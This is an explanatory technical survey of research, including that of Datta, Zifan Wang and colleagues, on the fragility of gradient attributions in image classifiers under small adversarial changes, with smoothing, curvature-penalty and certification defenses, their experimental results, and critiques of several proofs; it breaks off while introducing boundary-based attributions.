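# Anupam Datta and colleagues on robust, smoothed gradient attributions for neural networks

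## What gradient attributions are and how small image changes alter them

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as "cat" or "dog". It predicts the class with the highest score. A feature attribution assigns each part of the input a number that measures how much that part contributed to a chosen score. Plotted as an image, these numbers highlight the regions the prediction is supposedly based on. Analysts use such plots in fields like medical imaging to check what a classifier responds to. In a gradient attribution, the numbers are computed from derivatives of the score.

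Between 2020 and 2022, a group at Carnegie Mellon University published three papers on the reliability of these attributions, all with Zifan Wang as first author and Anupam Datta as a co-author. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, 2020), which they wrote with Haofan Wang, Ramkumar, Piotr Mardziel and Matt Fredrikson, studied why small changes to an image rearrange its attribution and how to prevent it. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) compared attribution methods by whether the features they highlight are necessary or sufficient for the prediction. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2022), by Zifan Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, explained why networks trained to withstand manipulated images have clearer attributions.

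### Three ways to turn a gradient into an attribution

An image is a vector $x$ with $d$ entries. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network computes a score $f_c(x)$ for every class $c$ and predicts $F(x) = \arg\max_c f_c(x)$. Below, $f$ without a subscript is the score of the predicted class. Its gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the vector of its $d$ partial derivatives. Entry $i$ is the rate at which the score changes as $x_i$ increases and the other entries stay fixed.

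The saliency map is this gradient and nothing more:

$$g_{\text{SM}}(x) = \nabla f(x).$$

Saliency maps have a known weakness called saturation. Suppose a score rises one-for-one with one input until that input reaches 1, then stays flat. When the input is 2, the derivative is zero, so the input's value in the saliency map is also zero, even though setting the input to zero would lower the score by 1.

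Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by averaging gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x_b$, often a black image, to the input:

$$g_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - x_b) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x_b + t(x - x_b)\big)\,dt,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the example, with a baseline of zero, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is one half, and one half times 2 gives 1, exactly the difference in score. This holds in general and goes by the name of completeness: the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x_b)$.

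SmoothGrad, which the group calls Smooth Gradient, averages the gradient over random neighbours of the input:

$$g_{\text{SG}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(x,\sigma^2 I)}\,\nabla f(z).$$

The neighbours are copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added. In practice, an average over a few dozen copies approximates the expectation.

### Why the gradient of a ReLU network jumps

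Most of the networks in this literature use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. Such a network is linear within each of many regions of input space, because the same units are active throughout a region. The gradient is therefore constant inside a region and changes abruptly at its edge. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant.

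The score $f(x_1,x_2) = \max(x_1,x_2)$, which a ReLU network can compute, shows how a small change in the input can alter an attribution. At $(1.01, 1.00)$ the score is 1.01 and the saliency map is $(1, 0)$. At $(0.99, 1.00)$ the score is 1.00 and the saliency map is $(0, 1)$. The input changes by only 0.02 and the score by 0.01, but the attribution shifts entirely from the first feature to the second. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of $(0,0)$ shifts in the same way, from $(1.01, 0)$ to $(0, 1.00)$. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes only from about $(0.53, 0.47)$ to $(0.47, 0.53)$, because at both points its noisy copies of the input fall on both sides of the line $x_1 = x_2$.

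The gradient can jump at an edge of this kind even in the middle of the region that the network labels "cat", far from any decision boundary (the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes). An attribution can therefore change while the prediction stays the same.

### Attacks on predictions and attacks on attributions

Both kinds of attack search for a small change $\delta$ to the image, usually under the limit $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, meaning no single value changes by more than $\epsilon$. An attack on the prediction searches for a $\delta$ that changes the predicted class. If no such $\delta$ exists, the network has prediction robustness at that image and radius $\epsilon$.

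Adversarial training is the standard way to improve prediction robustness. It replaces the usual training goal, low loss $\ell$ on each image $x$ with label $y$, by low loss on the worst image nearby:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x', y; \theta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner step looks for the altered image on which the network does worst, and the outer step adjusts the weights to do better on it.

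An attribution attack leaves the class alone. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, a paper published at the AAAI conference in 2019, posed it as a constrained optimization problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(g(x),\, g(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\;\; F(x+\delta) = F(x).$$

Here $D$ is the dissimilarity measure the attacker chooses. The attacker may want to lower the rank of the pixels with the highest attributions, move the highlighted area as far as possible, or move it onto a chosen part of the image. Someone who checks only the predicted labels will not notice the change. Attribution robustness means that nearby inputs receive similar attributions.

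Protection against one attack may not fully carry over to the other. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that the most damaging direction is the same for both attacks in a model with a single non-linear unit, but that the two directions can be orthogonal in deeper networks. They compared the angles on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, pointed out another gap, which follows from completeness. When Integrated Gradients is applied to the loss, with the clean image as baseline and the altered one as input, the attributions sum to the rise in loss. Adversarial training holds down that sum, but large positive and negative attributions can still cancel within it, so its control over individual attributions can be weak.

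### Four measures of similarity

Wang and colleagues compared the attribution maps before and after an attack with four measures, three of which they took over from Ghorbani's group.

| Measure | What it compares | More stable when |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k intersection | Share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that both maps have in common | Higher |
| Rank correlation | Order of all pixels by score: 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders, −1 for reversed ones | Higher |
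| Displacement of the centre of mass | Distance between the score-weighted average positions in the two maps | Lower |
| Cosine distance | One minus the cosine of the angle between the maps as vectors | Lower |

They added cosine distance because its range does not depend on the number of pixels, which makes results comparable across datasets. Each measure has a weakness. Top-k intersection ignores every pixel outside the top k, while rank correlation weights the order of thousands of unimportant pixels as heavily as that of the important ones. The centre of mass does not move if the scores spread out evenly around it. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top 1,000.

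### The early evidence, 2017 to 2019

Ghorbani and colleagues tested three attribution methods on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, using 512 correctly classified pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The methods were saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input back through the network. When they randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8, the original and noisy images shared on average fewer than 30% of their 1,000 highest-ranked pixels, for all three methods. Deliberate attacks of the same size changed the attributions far more, without changing the predicted label. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack. In one example, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the highlighted area moved to a cloud above the truck.

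Their explanation rests on high dimension together with non-linearity. To first order, a change $\delta$ alters the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a model $S = q(w^\top x)$ and the change $\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, the importance of every feature changes by the relative amount

$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{q''(w^\top x)}{q'(w^\top x)}.$$

If $w$ has Euclidean length 1, the sum of its absolute weights $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as $\sqrt{d}$, about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image, so many invisible changes can add up to a large effect. As this account predicts, the small CIFAR-10 images proved less fragile than ImageNet's. The calculation assumes a smooth network, though. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero inside each linear region, and the gradient changes at the boundaries between regions.

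In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (NeurIPS 2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues went beyond disturbing attributions and controlled what they looked like. They took pairs of ImageNet images and altered one image in each pair so that its attribution resembled the other's. For instance, they made a dog image's map look like a cat's. They did this for 100 images with each of six methods, including the saliency map and Integrated Gradients, on the network VGG-16. No classification changed, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of one thousandth. They found comparable results on three more architectures and on CIFAR-10, so the effect is unlikely to be a quirk of one network.

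They also supplied the geometric picture on which the Carnegie Mellon group built. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. An attack that keeps the score constant moves along the surface. If the perpendicular swings round over a short distance, the surface must be sharply curved. For smooth networks Dombrowski and colleagues proved the bound

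$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0),$$

where $n$ is the gradient scaled to unit length, $\lambda_{\max}$ the strongest curvature nearby and $d$ the distance between the two images measured along the surface. A ReLU network has kinks, where the curvature is infinite, and there the bound offers no protection.

Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the fragility of saliency maps to the network rather than the method, because a saliency map correctly gives the network's local sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. Datta's group takes the same view in its first paper, which focuses on the geometry of the model.

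### Measurements on current architectures

Those experiments used convolutional networks that are now old. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) measured attributions on 1,000 ImageNet images for one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven vision transformers and hybrids, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They measured stability with max-sensitivity, the largest change in an attribution among a few randomly perturbed copies of the image, so a lower value means a more stable attribution.

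| Network | Saliency map | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.770 | 0.887 | 0.242 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.692 | 1.110 | 0.699 |
| Swin-B | 1.240 | 1.114 | 0.638 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.892 | 1.085 | 0.254 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.123 | 1.211 | 0.500 |
| MobileViT | 0.804 | 0.858 | 0.275 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.787 | 0.913 | 0.270 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.930 | 1.745 | 0.299 |

The saliency map is less stable on all the newer networks than on ResNet-50, and least stable on ViT-B/16, the plainest transformer. SmoothGrad is the most stable of the three methods on every network. Small differences mean little, because the networks differ in size as well as design and the averages come from a single random seed with three perturbed copies per image. The perturbations were random, not adversarial. Wang and colleagues objected in 2020 that random sampling in so many dimensions may never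 find the perturbation an adversary would.

However, deliberate manipulation still works on newer kinds of model. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports targeted changes to the explanation maps of models based on CLIP, which matches images with text. The changes did not alter the models' predictions.

### Does top-k overlap exaggerate the problem?

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argued that part of the reported fragility comes from the metrics used to measure it. If every highlighted pixel moves one place to the left, the map looks the same to a viewer, but the top-k intersection may drop sharply. They found that random noise could look as strong as a purpose-built attack by this measure. Rank correlation and pixel-by-pixel distances, such as cosine distance, have the same defect. Of the four measures above, only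 the displacement of the centre of mass avoids it, since a shift of one pixel moves the centre by one pixel.

Their alternative metric counts a new top-k pixel as a match if it lies within a small window around an old one. With windows of 7 × 7 pixels, the saliency map's score for a normally trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet under random noise rises from 0.38 to 0.79, and that of Integrated Gradients rises from 0.26 to 0.71. The choice of metric matters less for their conclusion about adversarial training, which made attributions more stable on small datasets but not on ImageNet.

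The wide window gives even unrelated maps a high score, though. Scatter 1,000 pixels at random over a 224 × 224 image, and their 7 × 7 windows cover about 62% of it. A second, unrelated map would score around 0.62, against 0.02 for plain top-k intersection. Real attributions cluster, which lowers that chance level, but 0.79 is still less impressive than it looks. Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people, and report that 70% of responses agreed with their measure and 30% with top-k intersection. The 70% combines the answers that the two maps were the same, that they differed but both related to the image, and that the perturbed map was better. Only a preference for the original map counted towards the 30%.

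The objection weakens the most quoted number from the early work, the overlap of under 30% after random noise. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves observed that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, and that the shift in the centre of mass tracked visible change best. The objection applies much less to the deliberate attacks. In those, a highlight moved from a truck to a cloud and a dog's map came to resemble a cat's, which are much larger changes than a shift of a pixel or two.

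Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, accept the criticism and extend it. They count two images as similar only if the network also gives them nearly the same score for the predicted class; otherwise a changed attribution may correctly reflect a changed output. They trained a good and a poor network on each of three datasets (83.9% and 56.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, for example) and generated similar images under the new definition. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, whereas an older sensitivity measure ranked them differently. They want a score that doesn't depend on how robust the network is. Such a score suits someone choosing between methods, but it leaves out the network property that Ghorbani and colleagues held responsible for the changes in attributions and that the Carnegie Mellon group set out to change.

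## Making attributions stable by smoothing the model

Dombrowski and colleagues had argued that attributions are unstable where the model's score surface bends sharply. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang and colleagues build on this account and propose two remedies: averaging the gradient over a neighbourhood of the image, which needs no retraining, and training the network so that its surface bends less.

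### Stability as a Lipschitz condition

A Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. Wang and colleagues apply this idea to the attribution itself. An attribution $g$ is locally robust around $x$, with coefficient $\lambda$, if

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2 \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

for every $x'$ within distance $\delta$ of $x$. It is globally robust if the inequality holds for all pairs of inputs. A low $\lambda$ means a stable attribution. The model has a Lipschitz constant of its own, $L$, which limits how steep the score can be, whereas $\lambda$ limits how fast the gradient can change.

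In Theorem 1 they claim that $L$ controls the $\lambda$ of the saliency map, up to a constant factor. The proof takes the point $x^*$ in the neighbourhood at which the ratio is largest. Both gradients have length at most $L$, so they differ by at most $2L$, and

$$\lambda \le \frac{2L}{\|x - x^*\|_2}.$$

The denominator is a problem because $x^*$ can be arbitrarily close to $x$. As the two points approach each other, the bound grows without limit while $L$ stays the same.

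A limit $L$ on a function's slope does not limit how quickly its gradient changes. The function $f(x) = |x|$ is never steeper than 1, so $L = 1$. But its gradient is 1 at $x = 0.001$ and −1 at $x = -0.001$, a change of 2 over a distance of 0.002, or a ratio of 1,000. At points ten times closer to zero, the ratio is 10,000. Rounding off the corner does not restore a limit that depends only on $L$. The function $\sqrt{x^2 + \eta^2}$ is smooth and no steeper than $|x|$, but at zero its gradient changes at the rate $1/\eta$, which grows without bound as $\eta$ shrinks. The limit on slope implies only that two gradients differ by at most $2L$, so a model with a small $L$ has short gradients that can still reverse direction.

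### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred model

The argument for averaging is sounder. Define a blurred model whose score at $x$ is the average score over noisy copies of $x$:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\, f(x + \varepsilon).$$

Proposition 1 states that $\nabla f_\sigma(x)$ is exactly SmoothGrad, because the noise does not depend on $x$ and the derivative of the average is therefore the average of the derivatives. Dombrowski and colleagues had found an approximate version for networks with one hidden layer, and Wang and colleagues extended it to arbitrary networks. The result requires signed gradients, so an implementation that averages absolute values instead no longer computes the gradient of the blurred model.

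Theorem 2 bounds the instability of SmoothGrad everywhere by

$$\lambda \le \frac{2F}{\sigma^2},$$

where $F$ is the largest absolute output of the model. The proof writes the matrix of second derivatives of $f_\sigma$ as

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(x,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[\big((z-x)(z-x)^\top - \sigma^2 I\big)\, f(z)\Big].$$

It contains no derivative of $f$, so kinks in $f$ are not a problem. Each of the two terms in the bracket contributes at most $F\sigma^2$, which gives the bound.

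For $|x|$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the smoothed gradients at 0.001 and −0.001 are about 0.008 and −0.008. The ratio of the change in gradient to the change in input falls from 1,000 to about 8. If the function is capped at $F = 1$, Theorem 2 gives an upper bound of 200. Applying the same argument to the gradient instead of the score gives the tighter bound $\lambda \le \sqrt{2/\pi}\,L/\sigma$, or roughly $0.8L/\sigma$, which $|x|$ attains. The original model's Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore limits how fast the smoothed model's attribution can change.

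For real images, the bound in Theorem 2 is too loose to be useful. If the score is a class probability, so that $F = 1$, pixel values range from 0 to 1, and $\sigma = 0.2$, then $\lambda$ is at most 50. An attack that changes every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 shifts the image by a Euclidean distance of about 12, so the bound on the change in attribution is about 600. But a SmoothGrad attribution in this setting has a length of at most about 4, so two of them cannot differ by more than 8. Evidence that smoothing protects against attacks of realistic size therefore has to come from experiments.

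According to Proposition 2, SmoothGrad has a smaller upper bound on $\lambda$ than the saliency map whenever $\sigma > \sqrt{\delta F/L}$. But a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller $\lambda$. Around $x = 0.15$, with $\delta = 0.05$, the saliency map of the capped $|x|$ is 1 throughout, so its $\lambda$ is zero. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.25$ satisfies the condition, yet it changes at a rate of about 2.7 there, because smoothing spreads the saliency map's abrupt jump at zero into milder changes over a wide area that includes this neighborhood.

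Uniform Gradient, the group's variation on the same idea, draws the noise uniformly from a range of radius $r$ around the input instead of from a Gaussian. It was inspired by Laplacian smoothing in computer graphics, which replaces each point of a surface with an aggregate of its neighbours. On $|x|$ with $r = 0.1$, the gradients at ±0.001 become ±0.01, so the difference between the gradients is 10 times the distance between the inputs.

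The noise level $\sigma$ affects what the map shows, so two analysts who choose different values can get different maps of the same network. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) describes the combination of gradient and Gaussian noise as a band-pass filter, because taking the gradient amplifies the model's rapid variations, the noise suppresses them, and $\sigma$ determines which band of frequencies passes through.

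### Penalizing curvature during training

Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR) starts from Theorem 3. To first order, the gradient changes within distance $\delta$ by at most $\delta$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, that is, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. A ReLU network's class scores have no curvature inside a linear region, so there is nothing to minimize. The training loss does curve, because it passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived that curvature in closed form:

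$$\tilde H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top.$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the gradient of the score for class $i$, and $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. SSR multiplies the largest eigenvalue of $\tilde H$ by a penalty weight $\beta$ and a scaling factor $s$, then adds the result to the ordinary loss.

For an ImageNet picture, $\tilde H$ has over 22 billion entries, so Wang and colleagues avoid building it. They factor the middle matrix as $MM^\top$ and set $B = WM$, so that $\tilde H = BB^\top$. The much smaller matrix $B^\top B$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues and only one row and column per class, which makes it 10 × 10 for CIFAR-10.

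The case of two classes makes clear what the penalty does. With probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the middle matrix is $p(1-p)$ times $\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$, so

$$\tilde H = p(1-p)\,(w_1 - w_2)(w_1 - w_2)^\top,$$

and its only non-zero eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\|w_1 - w_2\|^2$. The vector $w_1 - w_2$ is the gradient of the lead that one class has over the other. SSR therefore penalizes the length of this gradient, and does so most where the model is unsure: the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at 99% confidence.

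The formula holds $W$ fixed, so it leaves out how $W$ changes from one linear region to the next, and these changes make a ReLU network's attributions jump. Shorter gradients make the jumps smaller, but the theory gives no reason to expect the gradients' directions to agree better, so this has to be tested by measurement.

### Attacks on smoothed attributions

Wang and colleagues attacked 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and Flower, a set of flower photographs, on the small network ResNet-20, and 1,000 ImageNet images on a standard ResNet-50. They used the top-k attack from Ghorbani's group and the targeted one from Dombrowski's, limiting the change in each pixel value to 2, 4, 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each score is the area under a curve of average distance against the base-2 logarithm of the limit. The curve is three units wide, so a score of 0.93 corresponds to an average cosine distance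 of about 0.31.

These are the cosine-distance scores under the top-k attack, where lower means more stable:

| Dataset | Saliency map | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Flower | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

On ImageNet, both kinds of averaging roughly halve the saliency map's score, and they help on all four similarity measures. Neither gives a consistent gain on CIFAR-10, where Integrated Gradients, which adds no noise, beats both smoothed methods. SmoothGrad has the lowest rank correlation of the four methods on CIFAR-10 and the smallest shift in the centre of mass. Uniform Gradient has a nearly perfect top-20 overlap there, 2.94 out of 3, but a poor cosine distance. The overlap stays between 2.94 and 2.98 however the network was trained, so it is not very informative.

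Datta and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad does better on small images and Uniform Gradient on large ones, but the noise settings make this hard to judge. On the two small datasets, Uniform Gradient's noise had a radius of 4, which gives a standard deviation of 2.3, while SmoothGrad's noise had a standard deviation of about 25, a tenth of the pixel range. Uniform Gradient may have done worse there simply because it had so little noise.

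### Training methods compared

Wang and colleagues trained separate ResNet-20 models on CIFAR-10 with SSR, adversarial training and IG-NORM, a method from Chen and colleagues. IG-NORM adds a penalty to the training loss. It computes Integrated Gradients of the loss from the clean image to a nearby altered image, chosen to make the sum of their absolute values as large as possible, and uses that sum as the penalty. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative attributions from canceling. The table gives cosine-distance scores under the top-k attack.

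| Training | Saliency map | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.62 | – | – |
| SSR | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

SSR clearly helps, and since cosine distance ignores length, it must affect the direction of the gradients as well. IG-NORM's scores are much lower still, but its network misclassifies half of its training images, and a network that has learned little can have very stable attributions. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) report an extreme case in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. After they replaced the activation functions of a trained ResNet-50, its measured sensitivity was 0.00 and its accuracy was 10%, no better than chance on ten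 classes.

The 49.5% is probably the result of failed optimization rather than an unavoidable effect of the method. On four other datasets, Chen and colleagues found that IG-NORM lowered test accuracy by 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points. They also warned that training becomes unstable in deeper networks. Wang and colleagues found IG-NORM sensitive to the initial weights and reported the best result from several attempts.

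SSR's lead over adversarial training also needs a caveat, because the adversarial training used a weak setting. It allowed changes of total Euclidean length 0.25 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is less than one step of a single colour value. Wang and colleagues noticed that adversarial training gave much more stable attributions when they rescaled the data to run from 0 to 1. Even with the weak setting, it beat SSR in some cases, such as on Integrated Gradients under the targeted attack (0.29 against 0.33).

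SSR is sensitive to its settings. As $\beta$ rose from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, training accuracy after 25 epochs fell from 81% to 78%, 70% and 62%, and on some measures stability did not improve. The scaling factor $s$ depends on the units of the data. A value of $1$ worked for data between 0 and 1, and $10^6$ worked for data between 0 and 255. Some adjustment is needed because stretching the inputs by 255 divides the curvature by $255^2$, about 65,000.

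Strong adversarial training stabilized attributions very well on ImageNet. For a publicly released ResNet-50 trained against changes of up to 8 in each pixel value, the scores under the top-k attack were 0.31 for the saliency map, 0.18 for Integrated Gradients, 0.22 for SmoothGrad and 0.21 for Uniform Gradient. This network's raw saliency map is more stable than any smoothed map of the ordinary network. Kamath and colleagues later found no such benefit on ImageNet, though they measured stability differently.

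### Do attacks transfer between methods?

Attacking the saliency map takes far less computation than attacking SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, which requires differentiating through dozens of gradients at every step. If an attack on the saliency map also distorts the other maps, the attacker doesn't need to know which method the analyst uses. Wang and colleagues altered 200 ImageNet images to shift the centre of mass of the saliency map, then computed all four attributions on the altered images. The cosine-distance scores were 1.01 for the saliency map, 0.79 for Integrated Gradients, 0.47 for SmoothGrad and 0.41 for Uniform Gradient.

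They read this as evidence that smooth geometry resists transferred attacks. But the last three numbers are almost the same as the 0.76, 0.49 and 0.41 from the direct top-k attacks, so attacking a smoothed map directly did no more damage than transferring an attack from the saliency map. The direct attacks may have been weak, in which case the smoothed methods are less robust than they look. Or the noise may swamp the perturbation. *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (Joo, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) gives that explanation for its own finding that SmoothGrad withstands attacks. The experiment also used a single, ordinarily trained network, so it compares attribution methods rather than smooth and rough models.

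### The normalization objection

Joo and colleagues' main point is that the $\ell_2$ criterion for robustness, the Euclidean distance between two gradients, depends on the gradients' scale. Software rescales an attribution before displaying it, so only the relative sizes of the attribution scores matter to a viewer. Halving the final layer's weights halves every class score, every gradient and the measured instability, but does not change the predicted class or the displayed map.

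For the cosine distance between gradients a distance $\epsilon$ apart they derived, to first order, an upper bound of the form

$$\frac{\epsilon\,\|H\|_F}{\|\nabla f\|_2},$$

where $\|H\|_F$ measures the overall size of the curvature. What counts is curvature relative to gradient length, and shrinking both achieves nothing.

The objection applies directly to the Lipschitz condition in Definition 6 of the 2020 paper. It applies less directly to SSR, which penalizes the curvature of the loss. In the two-class formula, halving an image's scores cuts the penalty to about a quarter when the model is near even odds, but roughly doubles it when the model is 99% confident. The experiments also used cosine distance, which ignores scale, so rescaling alone cannot explain the gains.

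As a remedy, Joo and colleagues penalize both the $\ell_2$ and the cosine distance between the gradient at an image and at a randomly chosen neighbour. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the cosine similarity of saliency maps under random noise rose from 0.790 with ordinary training to 0.913 with the $\ell_2$ penalty alone and 0.942 with both. Most of the improvement therefore came from the $\ell_2$ distance, the criterion they criticize. Accuracy fell from 79% to 78%. A method by Dombrowski's group (not SSR), which penalizes the size of the second-derivative matrix, reached only 0.830 and took almost 14 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 5 times for Joo and colleagues' method.

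### Guarantees against every attack

Experiments can only show that particular attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no change below a given size can succeed. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, a separate team in Singapore, sought one for attributions averaged uniformly over a ball of radius $r$. The balls around an image and its altered copy overlap, so the two averages can differ only through the parts that do not. If no attribution is longer than $M$, the average $h(x)$ shifts by at most $a = M V_U/V_S$, where $V_U$ is the volume outside the overlap and $V_S$ that of one ball. From this they conclude that the cosine similarity is at least

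$$\frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2 + a^2}}.$$

That last step is wrong. The formula gives the angle for a shift perpendicular to $h(x)$, but a shift that also points backwards produces a larger angle. The function $|x|$ is a counterexample. With $r = 0.1$, the averages at 0.001 and −0.001 are 0.01 and −0.01, so their cosine similarity is −1, while the formula gives a minimum of at least 0.45. The correct minimum is $\sqrt{1 - a^2/\|h(x)\|^2}$ if $a$ is smaller than $\|h(x)\|$, and there is no useful guarantee otherwise. The bounds that Wang and Kong report, 0.30 to 0.64 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet, are all in the range where $a$ is larger than $\|h(x)\|$.

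Smoothing does not always make attributions more stable when a network has already been trained for robustness. In Datta and colleagues' attack experiments on CIFAR-10, uniform smoothing raised the top-k overlap of saliency maps from 0.34 to 0.39 for an ordinary network but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.63 for one trained with IG-NORM.

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify individual pixels by a vote. They compute the attribution on 100 noisy copies of an image and record whether each pixel lands in the top K per cent. If a pixel has the same status with a probability above 75%, they can certify with 99.9% confidence that the vote will give it that status under any change to the image of Euclidean length below 0.10. They tested twelve methods on five ImageNet classifiers. At the level of input pixels, they could certify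 almost no pixels for the saliency map or Integrated Gradients. The best results came from RISE, which hides random parts of the image and measures how the output changes, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network by fixed rules.

The radius of 0.10 is small. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image with values from 0 to 1, it amounts to about 0.07 of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, roughly a thirtieth of the weakest attack in the 2020 experiments. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) consider earlier certificates too conservative and too dependent on heavy smoothing, which reduces accuracy. They settle for probabilistic guarantees, estimated by sampling, and find that mild smoothing gives a better balance of accuracy and stability.

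### Stability without a penalty

Mehrpanah and colleagues count SSR among the explicit curvature penalties and object that such methods need too much computation, about four times as much as standard training in their experiments. They instead propose raising the learning rate, the size of each training step, because large steps tend to drive training out of sharply curved regions of weight space. They prove, under several idealized assumptions, that lower curvature in the weights brings lower curvature in the input.

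They tested this on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For ResNet-50, the worst-case change in the gradient's direction fell from 0.61 with baseline training to 0.10 with a high learning rate. It was 0.11 with an explicit penalty on gradient length and 0.21 with adversarial training. Accuracy was 77% for the baseline, 83% with the high learning rate and 84% with the explicit penalty. They trained every network from scratch on this small dataset, so the result may not carry over to large pretrained models.

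For vision transformers, the benefit depends on the kind of attribution. Gradient attributions became more stable, from 0.11 to 0.07. Maps built from attention weights, which measure how strongly the network links each image patch to the others, often did not, and could even become less stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues trace this to the softmax normalization in the attention layers, which lets attention concentrate on fewer patches at higher learning rates and so leaves more room for an attack to move it. When they replaced softmax with unnormalized attention, the high learning rate stabilized those maps too.

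## Why robust models give clearer attributions

The saliency map of an ordinary image classifier usually looks like scattered noise. Adversarial training is meant only to make predictions stable, but afterward the same computation often produces a recognizable outline of the object. Tsipras and colleagues called this an "unexpected benefit" of robustness, as Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*.

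Wang and colleagues (2022) propose a geometric explanation. They argue that in a robust network, the gradient at an image is close to the normal vector of a nearby decision boundary (the direction perpendicular to it), so the attribution shows how the network separates one class from another.

### From one boundary to many

A binary linear classifier predicts the positive class when $w^\top x + b > 0$. Its decision boundary is flat, and $w$ is perpendicular to it. The gradient of the score is $w$ at every input, so the saliency map, SmoothGrad and the averaged gradient inside Integrated Gradients all equal $w$. Other directions can also raise the score, but the shortest path across the boundary runs along $w$.

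The boundary of a ReLU network consists of many flat pieces, and the gradient at $x$ depends only on the linear region that contains $x$. If the nearest piece of the boundary passes through that region, the gradient is normal to it. Otherwise, the gradient is normal to the hyperplane that would be the boundary if the region's linear formula held everywhere. That hyperplane may be farther from $x$ than the nearest real boundary, or may not coincide with any real boundary.

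Wang and colleagues therefore define two attributions that use the boundary directly. Let $c$ be the class predicted at $x$, and $x'$ the nearest point at which the prediction changes. The Boundary-based Saliency Map (BSM) is the gradient at that point, and Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) takes the point as its baseline:

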